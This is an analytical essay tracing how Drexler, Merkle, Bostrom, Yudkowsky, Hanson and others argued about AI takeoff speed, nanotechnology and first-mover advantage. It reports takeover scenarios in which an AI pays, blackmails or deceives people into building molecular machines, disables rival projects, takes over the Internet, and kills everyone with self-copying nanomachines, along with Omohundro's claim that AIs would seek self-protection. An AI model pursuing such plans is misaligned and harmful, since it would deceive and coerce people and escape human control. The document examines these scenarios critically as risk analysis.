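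$$\frac{10\ \text{W}}{5 \times 10^{-15}\ \text{J}} = 2 \times 10^{15}$$

of these one-millimetre steps per second. Merkle reckoned that an impulse passes about one synapse per millimetre, so this is also a rough limit on the number of times synapses can operate each second. Merkle also tried counting synapses and scaling up from the retina, and settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for the whole brain.

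Merkle was sure that mature nanotechnology would produce a desktop computer capable of at least 10²⁵ gate operations a second. With the right software, it would equal between a billion and a trillion people. The comparison is generous because it counts one gate operation as equal to one operation in the brain, and even a simple addition takes dozens of gates. But dividing the lower figure by a thousand would still leave the equivalent of a million people.

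Ordinary chips were also improving quickly, and several forecasters thought they would be enough to match a brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that this would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower figure came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with programs that find edges in images. If computer power kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the fastest supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. The original paper mentions molecular nanotechnology only in a note about the longer term. In 2005 Bostrom added that IBM's Blue Gene/L had already passed Moravec's figure.

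The speed of takeoff depends more on how quickly computers improve after they match a brain. Bostrom pointed out that a human-level AI would think twice as fast each time its hardware doubled in speed. A millionfold speedup would take twenty doublings, or 30 years at 18 months per doubling. Nanocomputers might provide the same increase in one step.

They would still need software, but Drexler suggested that molecular machines could spare them from writing it. Neurobiologists could use machines the size of viruses to map a brain cell by cell, and engineers could then copy the pattern in faster materials. The engineers would need to understand how individual neurons work, but not how the pattern produces thought. Merkle (1989), in *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, saw this kind of copying as a fallback. He thought researchers would more likely combine what they learned from brains with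 what they learned from writing intelligent programs. His concern was that such a system would do roughly what its makers built it to do, and that the people who set its tasks might not be "someone we like very much". He was not worried that it would turn on its makers.

In a short mailing-list post, *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument*, Bostrom (1998) argued that copying human brains could lead to a very fast takeoff. He started from a world that already has general assemblers. People would use them to make "uploads", copies of human brains that run on computers, and run the best minds a million times faster than normal. Each upload would live through more than two thousand years in one day. The uploads would control a molecular laboratory directly, so they would never have to wait for human hands to test an idea. They would design and build better computers and move onto them,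 and Bostrom thought that all this could happen in less than 24 hours. The argument requires only weak superintelligence, which is faster than a human mind but not otherwise better.

Bostrom took the millionfold figure from Drexler's sketch of a mechanical nanocomputer about the size of a sugar cube. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave numbers for a similar device in a talk to a Foresight meeting in November 2007. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) argued that advanced AIs of almost any design would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. In the talk, Omohundro described the processor in *Nanosystems*, a cube 400 nanometres wide that does a billion calculations a second on 60 nanowatts. Ten billion of them would do 10¹⁹ calculations a second on about 600 watts. They would fit into a cubic millimetre, but Omohundro would spread them over a sugar cube to let the heat out.

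How fast a mind would run on this cube depends on how much computing a brain does:

| Estimate of the brain's operations per second | Speedup | Time the upload experiences in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Merkle, low) | 1,000,000 | About 2,700 years |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 100,000 | About 270 years |
| 10¹⁶ (Merkle, high) | 1,000 | Under 3 years |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, high) | 100 | 100 days |

Two thousand years in a day is therefore the optimistic end of the range for a single cube. More cubes would make up the difference, since a brain simulation should divide fairly easily among many processors. Even at Bostrom's highest estimate, 10,000 cubes would restore the millionfold speed. They would use 6 megawatts, less than half the power of Drexler's sapphire block.

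A bigger problem is that Bostrom's 24 hours start when the uploads are already running. By then somebody has developed assemblers, used them to build a brain scanner, mapped a brain and got the copy to work. The post shows how quickly the last stage might go but gives no estimate for these earlier ones, which could take decades in full public view.

### Which would come first

In the post, Bostrom wrote that the singularity might well happen before uploading, and used uploading only to argue that the singularity would happen no later than it. He did not predict that nanotechnology would come first. Drexler was more definite in 1986. He thought engineers could be confident of building assemblers because they could start from protein design, whereas true AI "will require new science" and so could not be firmly predicted. In *Engines of Creation*, narrow design programs help people make assemblers,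 which then build the fast general AI.

Freitas and Merkle agreed in 2004 that a basic replicator would probably come "long before" an AI, mainly because a replicator is much simpler. They estimated that even sophisticated cell-repair robots would need at most a billion operations a second of onboard computing, at least four orders of magnitude less than a human-level mind would need. They also noted that replicators appeared on Earth within about 0.8 billion years of the planet's formation, and that human intelligence took at least another 3.5 billion years to evolve.

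Neither comparison is very convincing. A short set of instructions can be extremely hard to carry out, and engineers who know exactly what a replicator should do may still lack the tools to make one. Evolution had to produce replicators first because it works only on things that copy themselves, but engineers could start with computer chips.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thought that nanotechnology and AI would speed each other up. In 2005 he expected full molecular manufacturing by about 2025 and human-level AI by about 2029, but he did not expect a sudden takeoff to follow. He argued that a hundred people from a shopping mall could do little to improve a human-level AI, and that an AI that had only just reached their level would do no better. He therefore put the great expansion of intelligence in the mid-2040s. Around the same time, a newsletter on the website of the Institute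 for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) predicted molecular manufacturing within ten years. Its writers, who called themselves experts in the field, left open whether AI would arrive first.

J. Storrs Hall, another writer on nanotechnology, thought Kurzweil had the order wrong. In The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), he predicted that AI would arrive well before nanotechnology could scan brains neuron by neuron, since by most estimates the hardware for AI already existed, though it was expensive. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, he added that runaway AI might be the first of the big problems to arrive because it doesn't need full molecular manufacturing.

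Vinge also relied on ordinary computers. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely because hardware was steadily improving, and mentioned Drexler mainly for the idea that people could use such minds safely by confining them. Moravec knew about assemblers, since he had reviewed Drexler's book for Technology Review (Moravec 1986, *Book Review: Engines of Creation*). But the forecast that Vinge took from him, that hardware would match the brain within ten to forty years, was also about the general trend in computers. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with it, although a minority suspected that computers might be as much as ten billion times too weak. If the minority had been right, nanocomputers might have been the only way to close the gap.

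So far, events have fit Hall's order better. The AI systems of the 2020s run on silicon chips, and 2025 has passed without anyone building an assembler. Omohundro thought the order hardly mattered, because whichever technology came first would produce the other within a few years. He argued that nanocomputers would be powerful enough to copy a brain by brute force, and that AI could solve "the last remaining hurdles" on the way to nanotechnology.

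For a takeover within days, though, it matters a great deal whether assemblers or AI comes first. If assemblers come first, a new AI could use them at once, but other people would have them too, along with years of designs for weapons and defences. If AI comes first, nobody else has assemblers, but the AI must get through all the slow early stages without them. *The Plan to Singularity* describes the second case and allows a couple of days for this early work, which Bostrom's uploads never have to do.

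## Rapid infrastructure, or acting on the world at an AI's speed

By getting through those early stages, an AI would gain what Yudkowsky called "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world on a large scale about as fast as the AI can think. Nanotechnology was always his main example, but over 25 years he changed his account of how the AI would get it, how long that would take and how much of his argument depended on it.

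The term predates *The Plan to Singularity*. Yudkowsky (1998) used it in *Singularity Analysis* while replying to Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*. More expected people to build human-level AI but doubted that it would leap straight to superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered in terms of the AI's intelligence, its hardware and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets out of the hardware. A smarter AI can rewrite its own program to be more efficient, which makes it smarter again. The process keeps going if each gain produces another at least as large, but if each gain is only half as large as the one before, the gains add up to no more than twice the first and the AI stalls.

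Hardware limits this process, because an AI that took over every computer on the Internet would still have only those computers. Yudkowsky expected its hardware to grow sharply only once the AI could advance technology itself, for example by designing better chips or helping with nanotechnology. He guessed that the AI would stall somewhere below human level, then rapidly surpass it and stop at an intelligence "sufficient for rapid infrastructure". He admitted that More could be right and that an AI might stay at human level for years, though he thought ten years was the upper limit.

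### A couple of days in 2010

Yudkowsky announced the plan on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, a message to the Extropians' email list, and set 2010 as its target date. *The Plan to Singularity* treats rapid infrastructure and nanotechnology as the same thing. He expected the AI to become clever enough to build nanotechnology at almost the same time as it became clever enough to run the project. The plan included a basement laboratory for secrecy, since an AI only slightly above human level might have trouble renting one without attracting attention. The basic equipment was also cheap, and he thought a laboratory would be easier to own than a supercomputer.

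The target date makes the forecast of "a couple of days" look less strange. Yudkowsky's best guesses for when each technology would arrive, if the others did not speed it up, were about 2010 for nanotechnology and 2020 for AI. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone, so he wanted to bring AI forward by a decade. On that schedule, the AI would have been finishing a technology that human engineers had almost completed. Yudkowsky did not rely on this, since he thought equipment from 2000 would probably be enough. But no assembler had been built by 2010, so the AI in later versions of the scenario has to do more of the work itself, although with better laboratory tools.

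In a note at the top of the document, Yudkowsky wrote that much of it had become obsolete since July 2000. His list of obsolete parts included the open-source strategy and the AI industry he had hoped to start, but not the nanotechnology forecast.

### A fast mind with slow hands

The fullest statement of this idea is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky first argued that a mind a million times faster than ours is physically possible. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times the minimum energy that physics requires. Drexler had reached a similar figure by comparing brains with particular electronic switches.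 Yudkowsky compared brains only with physical limits, so his argument doesn't depend on any one kind of computer, but it also gives no idea of when anyone could build such a mind.

Yudkowsky then took up the objection that a fast mind would be no great threat because it could act only as fast as its "manipulators", the hands and machines it works through. He considered this a failure of imagination, since no law of nature makes physical operations take seconds. Molecules interact in trillionths of a second or less, and the arms described in *Nanosystems* would make over a million movements a second.

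One second would feel like eleven and a half days to a mind running a million times faster than ours. A human hand moving at a metre per second would seem to move a thousandth of a millimetre each second, and a three-day delivery would seem to take 8,200 years. One of Drexler's arms would seem to make about one movement a second, roughly as fast as people work with their hands. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a human civilisation in a sealed box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms as slow as that hand would seem. He thought its people would put all their creativity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms.

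Another example in the chapter illustrates the physical bottleneck well, though Yudkowsky used it to explain why an AI's intelligence might jump. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942, splitting atoms released more than 99 percent of the neutrons almost at once and the rest after about ten seconds. The few late neutrons slowed the chain reaction so much that its intensity took two minutes to double. Without them, and with the same growth per generation, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, if an AI thinks very quickly but depends on couriers and laboratory staff, a few slow steps limit how fast it can act, and rapid infrastructure would remove those steps.

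### Speed and scale

Yudkowsky defined rapid infrastructure as "means of manipulating the external world on a large scale in fast time". Few technologies fit this definition. Electronics is fast and exists on a huge scale, but it mostly moves information. Robot factories can make physical things in quantity, but they work at roughly human speed. Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology would qualify because its elementary operations are fast and because atoms provide a ready supply of precise parts from which the machines can copy themselves.

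The second reason matters because speed alone would achieve little. A single assembler would need over a billion years to build one gram, so the AI would need enormous numbers of them. Assemblers could copy themselves without first making precise parts because, as Drexler had pointed out, atoms come ready-made.

In the formula *T* = *C*/*s* + *A*, the acting time *A* stays the same however fast the AI thinks. Rapid infrastructure would divide it by a second factor *r*, the speed of the AI's machines compared with human hands and equipment:

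$$T = \frac{C}{s} + \frac{A}{r}$$

If both factors were a million, a ten-year project would take about five minutes.

Yudkowsky came close to claiming this when he wrote that, once an AI has rapid infrastructure, "further events happen on the AI's timescale, not a human timescale". That may be true of single movements, but not of growth. Drexler's free-moving replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, which a mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience as 32 years. Phoenix's primitive nanofactory takes at least nine hours, which the same mind would experience as about a thousand years. Until it had enough machines, the AI would spend nearly all its time waiting. By human standards, even the nanofactory would multiply extremely quickly.

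### One week, or 19,200 years

Yudkowsky described "one imaginable fast pathway" to nanotechnology, without claiming to know the shortest. The AI learns to design proteins that do chosen jobs. Commercial laboratories make the molecules to order, and a person the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled combines them. The result is a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions from outside, much as a ribosome does. The AI uses it to build a better machine, and repeats this process, called bootstrapping, until it reaches full molecular manufacturing. Unlike the AI in the 2000 scenario, this one does not need its own laboratory.

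Yudkowsky thought the whole process might take about a week. At a millionfold speedup, the AI would have

$$7\ \text{days} \times 10^6 \approx 19{,}200\ \text{years}$$

to think during that time. The printed chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume has 19,500, which is slightly too high.

Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories boasted of a 72-hour turnaround. If shipping took one more day, the first batch would arrive after four days. If the AI used the results to design a second batch, that batch would arrive on the eighth day. A one-week schedule therefore leaves time for only one order, and all the later generations of tools have to fit into the remaining three days.

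The AI could order many variants at once, much as Drexler's assemblers would run experiments side by side. But if it needed ten rounds, each depending on the one before, the deliveries alone would take 40 days, and a hundred rounds would take more than a year. So the estimate of a week depends far more on how many rounds the AI needs than on whether it has 19 or 19,200 years to think.

Yudkowsky also started counting the week only once the AI could solve the protein folding problem, which means predicting the shape a chain of amino acids will take. Bostrom's 24 hours for uploads similarly leave out the early stages.

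Yudkowsky presented the scenario as speculative, calling it "strictly something I am thinking of" and supposing that he might find a better way if he had thousands of years to think. The AI would try another path if one failed, and he compared it to a hacker who combines several minor weaknesses in a computer system to gain full control.

Yudkowsky also assumed this much power as a design precaution. He thought that an AI designed to be safe even with unlimited power should be safe with less, just as a bridge built for trucks should carry cars, and that any design that wouldn't be safe with unlimited power was faulty. This is a sensible rule for designing safeguards, but it isn't evidence about what an AI could do in a week.

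He had earlier described only a benevolent AI. By this time, he also warned that an AI might neither love nor hate people, but that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

### No timetable in 2022

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, keeps the outline of the earlier scenario. An AI with Internet access orders proteins from outside laboratories, and someone mixes them without knowing the customer is an AI. The proteins form a crude first factory, which builds the intended machines. Yudkowsky adds that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts protein shapes.

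He no longer gave a time for any of this and instead stressed independence, writing that a sufficiently capable AI "will not find it difficult" to become overwhelmingly powerful without depending on human infrastructure. The change makes sense if the AI intends to kill people. An AI that relies on human power stations and chip factories would soon break down if no one were left to run them, so it needs its own infrastructure first, whether that takes a week or a year.

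The machines in the 2000 scenario were guardians that would disable nuclear weapons, but by 2022 they had become "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight, copy themselves from the elements in air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Drexler had long since abandoned free-moving replicators like these as inefficient, but an AI that wanted to spread its machines unnoticed might accept the inefficiency. Because they would use sunlight and air, the machines also wouldn't need the power supply and feedstock that tie a nanofactory to one place.

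Yudkowsky also used nanotechnology in the same list as a measure of how capable an AI is. He thought an AI able to build it would be so dangerous that its makers would have to avoid even a single serious failure. He also argued that stopping all other groups from building such an AI would take roughly the power to destroy the world's AI chips with nanomachines. He said he did not recommend this, and called it a mild overestimate of the power needed.

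Developers often improve an AI by letting it fail a huge number of times, but in another item on the list, Yudkowsky pointed out that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would cost too much. An AI that succeeded would have to apply skills it had learned on other problems. He made this point to show that the AI's good behaviour would also have to carry over to unfamiliar problems. It also means that the AI would have to design working molecular machines with very little practice, which is the second of the five premises.

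### What a lower bound proves

Yudkowsky called the 2022 scenario his "lower-bound model". He meant that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better, since nanotechnology is only a route that people have already thought of. In terms of time, if the nanotechnology route takes *T*ₙ and other routes take *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, the fastest one takes

$$T_{\text{best}} = \min(T_n, T_1, T_2, \ldots) \le T_n$$

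A better route can only shorten the time.

The inequality is correct, but it is useful only if the nanotechnology route works and is fast. If that route took fifty years, the inequality would show only that the AI needs at most fifty years, and anyone expecting a takeover within days would need another reason to think a fast route exists. Appealing to the AI's superior intelligence therefore can't replace an argument that nanotechnology would work.

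Finding a flaw in one route doesn't rule out the others, and the AI might take one of those. If four routes each had a one-in-three chance of working and were independent, the chance that at least one works would be about 80 percent. But the routes probably share some steps. If every route requires the AI to design complicated physical devices with few tests, and there is only a 30 percent chance that this is possible, then the chance that at least one route works can't exceed 30 percent, however many routes there are.

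In Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for Scientific American's blog network, Yudkowsky explained that each extra detail makes a story less probable, even when it makes the story sound more plausible. Elsewhere in the interview, he imagined children growing up "only to be killed by nanomachines in their sleep". He immediately added that this was vivid detail, and that he did not know whether nanomachines would be involved.

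It follows that "the AI wins somehow" is at least as probable as "the AI wins with nanotechnology". The first claim is also much harder to check, because it doesn't specify a method. A chemist can look for mistakes in a proposed route to nanotechnology.

### The evidence offered in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from living things, which already contain many kinds of molecular machines. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and their numbers can double in less than a day. Ribosomes make proteins to order, and proteins can build other materials, such as bone.

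This is good evidence that self-copying molecular machines can exist, but weaker evidence that they can work at an AI's speed. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside nerve cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, while Drexler's arm would move about 5,000 times as often.

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could greatly improve on biology, because evolution works under severe restrictions. Suppose an improvement needs five genes, none useful alone, and each occurs in 10 percent of the population. Only one organism in 100,000 would have all five, so evolution could hardly ever favour the combination. An engineer could make all five changes together. They also argue that proteins are poor building materials, since mostly weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, whereas every atom in diamond has strong bonds to its neighbours.

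*re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a forum post replying to Yudkowsky, distinguishes between several kinds of strength and notes that a large diamond crystal resists impacts less well than some protein materials. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that diamond is more fragile than iron. Fragility matters less for an assembler's arm, which mainly has to be stiff, than for large objects that might get hit.

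They rely on *Nanosystems* for machines better than those in cells, and point out that Drexler's calculations were deliberately cautious. Drexler analysed computers made of sliding rods because these were easier to analyse than electronic ones. Four years later, he and Merkle estimated, less cautiously, that another design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. Drexler's robot arm would have needed millions of atoms, while a later atom-by-atom sketch of a similar machine needed only 2,596. All of this is still theory, so it shows that the designs could be improved if the basic approach works, but not that the approach works.

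Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a speck of dust, at 100 atoms per bit. Feynman knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. More than sixty years later, the storage element in a two-terabyte memory card is bigger than Feynman's speck and holds about a fifty-seventh as much. The example shows that a sound lower bound on what is possible can come many decades before a device that reaches it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such progress to go much faster when AIs do the engineering.

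Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology, because this seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and the testing should not take very long. A commenter in *For FAI*, a forum discussion about whether nanotechnology was the best example to use, had doubted this. The commenter, who designed unusual arrangements of atoms for a living, found it hard to believe that people fail to make assemblers from bottles of chemicals only because they aren't clever enough. To the commenter, the task seemed like trying to build any Lego model you want by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded.

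Yudkowsky and Soares use almost the same image for ordinary chemistry. They answer, in effect, that the AI could start with ribosomes instead, which already join their building blocks in a chosen order. That is an advantage, but it only gets the AI as far as proteins. The AI would still have to use those proteins to make tools that can place individual atoms in hard materials, which nobody has done as generally as an assembler would need to.

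Speed matters less in this version. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence on existing hardware to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, so a week would give it at least 190 years of thinking, compared with 19,200 at a millionfold speedup. They also argue that a lead of a few months could be enough for an AI with nanotechnology to defeat all its competitors.

Yudkowsky estimated in 2000 that the AI would need a couple of days, and in 2008 that it would need about a week. *AGI Ruin* gives no figure. He also became more confident about the outcome. In 2000 he thought he might be "totally off base", but by 2022 he wrote that the AI would not find it difficult. These changes are compatible, since it is easier to be sure that an AI will find some way to win than to be sure how and when. But the more confident claim gives less support to a takeover within days, because it would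 also be true if the AI needed two years to build its own infrastructure.

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need nanotechnology to take over. They think it would most likely find something at least as powerful, but that humanity would lose even if it didn't. They deliberately left nanotechnology out of the takeover story in their book.

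## The first-mover advantage in takeoff scenarios

Rapid infrastructure mattered to people who thought about takeoff mainly because it would leave others so little time to act. If an AI could go from an ordinary research project to overwhelming physical power in a week, economic growth figures would give no warning, since they come out only every few months. A rival project only a month behind could be unable to catch up. Nobody could correct the winner afterwards, so the future would depend on that AI's goals.

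A simple model shows how much of this comes from the week. Suppose ten independent projects each reach some critical level of ability at a random moment within the same five years. The first one then needs a further time *D* to make itself unbeatable. The chance that it finishes before a second project even reaches the critical level is

$$\left(1 - \frac{D}{5\ \text{years}}\right)^{10}$$

| Time needed to become unbeatable | Chance of finishing before a second project reaches the critical level |
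|---|---|
| One day | Over 99% |
| One week | 96% |
| Six months | 35% |
| Two years | Under 1% |

Real projects copy one another, so they would probably arrive closer together. If all ten arrived within one year, a first AI that needed a week would still finish before any rival arrived about 82 percent of the time. One that needed two years would almost certainly have rivals before it finished, although it might still keep its lead.

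### The first-mover effect

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky described a first-mover effect, in which the outcome for everyone depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold. He assumed that the first AI past the threshold could wipe out humanity if it were hostile, and could stop any later AI from doing so if it were friendly. As a precedent, he cited our own species, which got slightly ahead of the chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology.

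Yudkowsky gave three examples of a first-mover advantage, each with a different threshold. In the first, an AI starts to improve itself and becomes superintelligent within weeks, while other projects are too few and too far behind to catch up. In the second, two AIs are almost level, but one solves protein folding three days before its rival and gets nanotechnology six hours ahead, then uses those six hours to disable the rival's research. In the third, an AI takes over the Internet and holds its competitors back with money, blackmail or persuasion.

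Only the example with the two close rivals needs nanotechnology, which makes a lead of a few hours enough. Whether six hours would really be enough depends on how fast the machines copy themselves. In that time, Drexler's free-moving replicator could double 21 times, making about two million copies, while Phoenix's primitive nanofactory wouldn't have finished its first copy.

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A "majoritarian" plan works if most people cooperate, a "unanimous" plan fails if anyone refuses, and a "local" plan needs only one group. He argued that if there is a first-mover effect, a local plan can work, because one group has to build a safe AI only once. But the group has to get it right the first time, and before anyone less careful succeeds.

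He thought the worst case, which he considered unlikely, would be a world in which any hostile AI could destroy humanity but no friendly AI could prevent it. People would then have to avoid ever creating a hostile AI, which he compared to dealing cards from a deck and hoping never to turn up the ace of clubs. He also argued that preparing for a first mover was safer, because a group that prepared for a sudden jump could change its plans if AI improved slowly, while a group that had counted on slow progress would have no time to adjust to a jump.

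### AI before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky always wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, but his reasons changed. In 2000 his main reason was that he expected a nanotechnological war. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he called such a war far more likely and more deadly than "grey goo", an accidental outbreak of replicators. He thought even the prospect of nanotechnology might start a nuclear war, which would set civilization back ten to fifty years and leave the survivors in the same race between nanotechnology and AI.

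He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. The priority then would be to get some people into self-sufficient space stations before armies had nanotechnological weapons, so he wanted engineers to design the stations in advance. Improving human brains would probably come too late, because machines that work safely inside a body are harder to make than weapons that work in the open air. He thought the most effective preparation would be to design a "brute-force" AI in advance and run it as soon as nanocomputers existed. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through an enormous number of possibilities, as chess computers do.

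By the time he wrote the *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter, this was close to what he feared. Nanocomputers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make safe, while a safe AI would help a great deal with the dangers of nanotechnology. If people got through the AI problem first, they would therefore have help with nanotechnology. If they got through nanotechnology first, the AI problem would be just as hard as before, and more people would be able to build an AI.

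Many nanotechnologists hoped to develop defences before weapons. Yudkowsky doubted they could, because a defence usually has to be more sophisticated than the weapon it stops. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine.

The argument depends on people being able to make the first AI safe. If they can't, building AI before nanotechnology only lets a hostile AI develop nanotechnology first.

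### Why nanotechnology might be different from computers

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and comments from an argument the two held mostly in late 2008 on a blog they shared. "Foom" was their word for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities. Hanson, the economist from the Extropians' email list, gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10 percent.

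In the post "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky asked why no country had ever used a lead in computing to take over the world. He answered that computer companies depend on too many other people. A company with better software still buys its chips and electricity from outside, and the software does little to make them cheaper. A molecular factory could build its own solar cells and use atoms as ready-made parts. Any improvement its owners made would therefore help with nearly everything they needed, and they could keep growing without the rest of the economy. He thought that someone given a modern computer in 1950 couldn't use it to take over the world, but that someone given a nanofactory and a library of designs perhaps could.

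He then imagined a hundred groups racing to build self-copying factories, with one group succeeding a week before the rest. If each factory copied itself in half a day, the leader's total would double 14 times that week, reaching about 16,000 factories by the time another group had its first.

Yudkowsky did not conclude that the leader would win. Somebody would still have to design weapons and get them to work. He also pointed out that self-copying comes in degrees, since a machine might make 90 or even 99 percent of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. By the time one country had a factory that could make all of its own parts, others would probably have factories that were nearly as good, and nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. He found the assumptions in *Nanosystems* cautious everywhere except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part would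 always fail visibly, immediately and without side effects.

For these reasons, he was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually without giving anyone a sudden advantage. What would change this was fast minds to do the designing. Yudkowsky imagined a world that already has full nanotechnology, in which one team gets working uploads a day before anyone else. On nanocomputers, the uploads might run 10,000 times as fast as people, so that one day would give them

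$$24\ \text{hours} \times 10{,}000 \approx 27\ \text{years}$$

of extra research even if they never got any faster. Yudkowsky expected them to spend the first hour or two making themselves faster still. If uploads came before nanocomputers and ran at a hundredth of human speed, a day's lead would be worth about 15 minutes of work.

In a later comment, he said that a group leading in nanotechnology could pull away from the others if everyone kept their advances secret, but probably not if they traded them. With AI, he thought one more discovery might put a group far ahead, even if everyone had shared everything up to that point. So he did not think nanotechnology would produce a first mover without an AI to provide the designs.

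### One project against the world economy

Hanson had been arguing against sudden change since the 1990s. In *The Singularity and Nanotechnology* (1996), he agreed with another member of the Extropians' list that everything would still cost something, and asked which prices would fall relative to others. In another message in the same thread, he accepted that nanotechnology would help engineers make better nanotechnology, but pointed out that this kind of feedback only implies change "at some speed", because people still have to imagine, test and market each design. In *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003), he identified five assumptions that separate ordinary forecasts from radical ones, of which the ability to put some atoms where we want them is only the first.

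Hanson did not expect growth to stay slow forever. According to IEET's *Next Big Thing*, a 2005 article that draws on his work, simple models allow an economy in which machines do almost every job to double in a month, a week or less. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would do the growing. If the whole economy doubles every week, a company that also doubles every week keeps the same share of it. A project that begins with a millionth of the world's capacity needs about 20 more doublings than the rest of the world to match it.

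Hanson thought this was unlikely because nearly every group gets most of its improvements from outside. Suppose a project becomes better at making improvements by a fraction *p*, but makes only a fraction *f* of the improvements it uses. Its overall progress then speeds up by only

$$f \times p$$

Yudkowsky gave the example of a project that produces 1 percent of the progress it uses. A 50 percent gain in its own productivity speeds up its progress by half a percent, and ten such gains would put it about 5 percent ahead of where it would have been. After the same ten gains, a project that produced all of its own progress would be moving 58 times as fast.

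Much of the debate was therefore about how large *f* could be. Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and led a team that set out in the 1960s to build computer tools and use them to build better ones. Engelbart understood the possibilities years before other people did, but his team never got far ahead of the world and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that a large community of builders and users supplies the small ones. He also looked at the three biggest jumps in growth so far, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. The gains had spread more evenly each time, which he thought was mainly because good ideas had become easier to copy.

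Yudkowsky replied that AIs would find it much harder to share. In 2008 AI programs had so little in common that hardly any could use what another had learned. He expected an AI to find it much easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to an AI with a different design. He also argued that sharing among AIs would not save people, because nobody can install an upgrade in a human brain, so a whole economy of AIs might take off together and leave humanity behind.

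Later developments have weakened the point about sharing. Most leading AI systems of the 2020s use the same basic design, the transformer, and their makers have often copied one another's methods. The point about human brains doesn't depend on the one about sharing, and it applies equally to a takeoff with many winners.

### A few mail-order proteins

Hanson made a similar argument about factories. In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, he wrote that futurists tend to imagine the future as a self-sufficient tribe, when people have become more dependent on one another. He thought Drexler's factories were an example of this imagined self-sufficiency. A factory that makes everything by itself has to handle quality control, waste and its own mistakes without human help, and Hanson thought this would take far better AI than anyone had.

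In "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson added that even fully automated production might not be local. In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because large machines were cheaper per unit of computing. They were wrong because sharing was a nuisance. Hanson thought futurists had drawn too broad a lesson from this and now assumed that every kind of production would move into the home. In industries that process bulk materials, the cost of a plant rises roughly with the two-thirds power of its output. A plant with eight times the output costs about four times as much, so the plant cost per unit is about half. Whether this saving outweighs the cost of delivery depends on the product.

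This matters for takeover because, as Hanson pointed out, an AI that depends on distant factories will find it harder to build what it needs in secret. Yudkowsky answered that a clever AI could invent excuses or pay bribes, and that laboratories already ordered proteins from outside companies. Hanson said that taking over the world might need "more than a few mail-order proteins". Yudkowsky asked why, since ribosomes are already fairly general molecular factories that can help to copy themselves. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence, because a week-old AI would have to know enough to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's combined.

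They never settled this. An AI could provide the automation that Hanson thought Drexler's factories lacked, which weakens part of Hanson's case. But it would also have to do the debugging that Yudkowsky thought *Nanosystems* had underestimated, on machines that nobody had built.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether talk of a first mover was dangerous. Hanson warned that any new technology becomes a kind of total war if enough people believe the winner will take everything, because they will stop sharing and cooperating. Yudkowsky thought this would depend on the technology itself. A hostile AI that was the only one with nanotechnology might value trading with people at 10 and taking over at 1,000, so he saw no reason for it to trade.

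He also didn't think a single winner had to be bad. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world in which one decision-maker, such as an AI or a democratic world government, has the final say. Yudkowsky was more afraid of a future without a singleton, in which many powerful groups would waste most of their resources on defending themselves and nobody could stop the worst of them. Hanson agreed that a singleton might be desirable, but worried that creating one might take a war.

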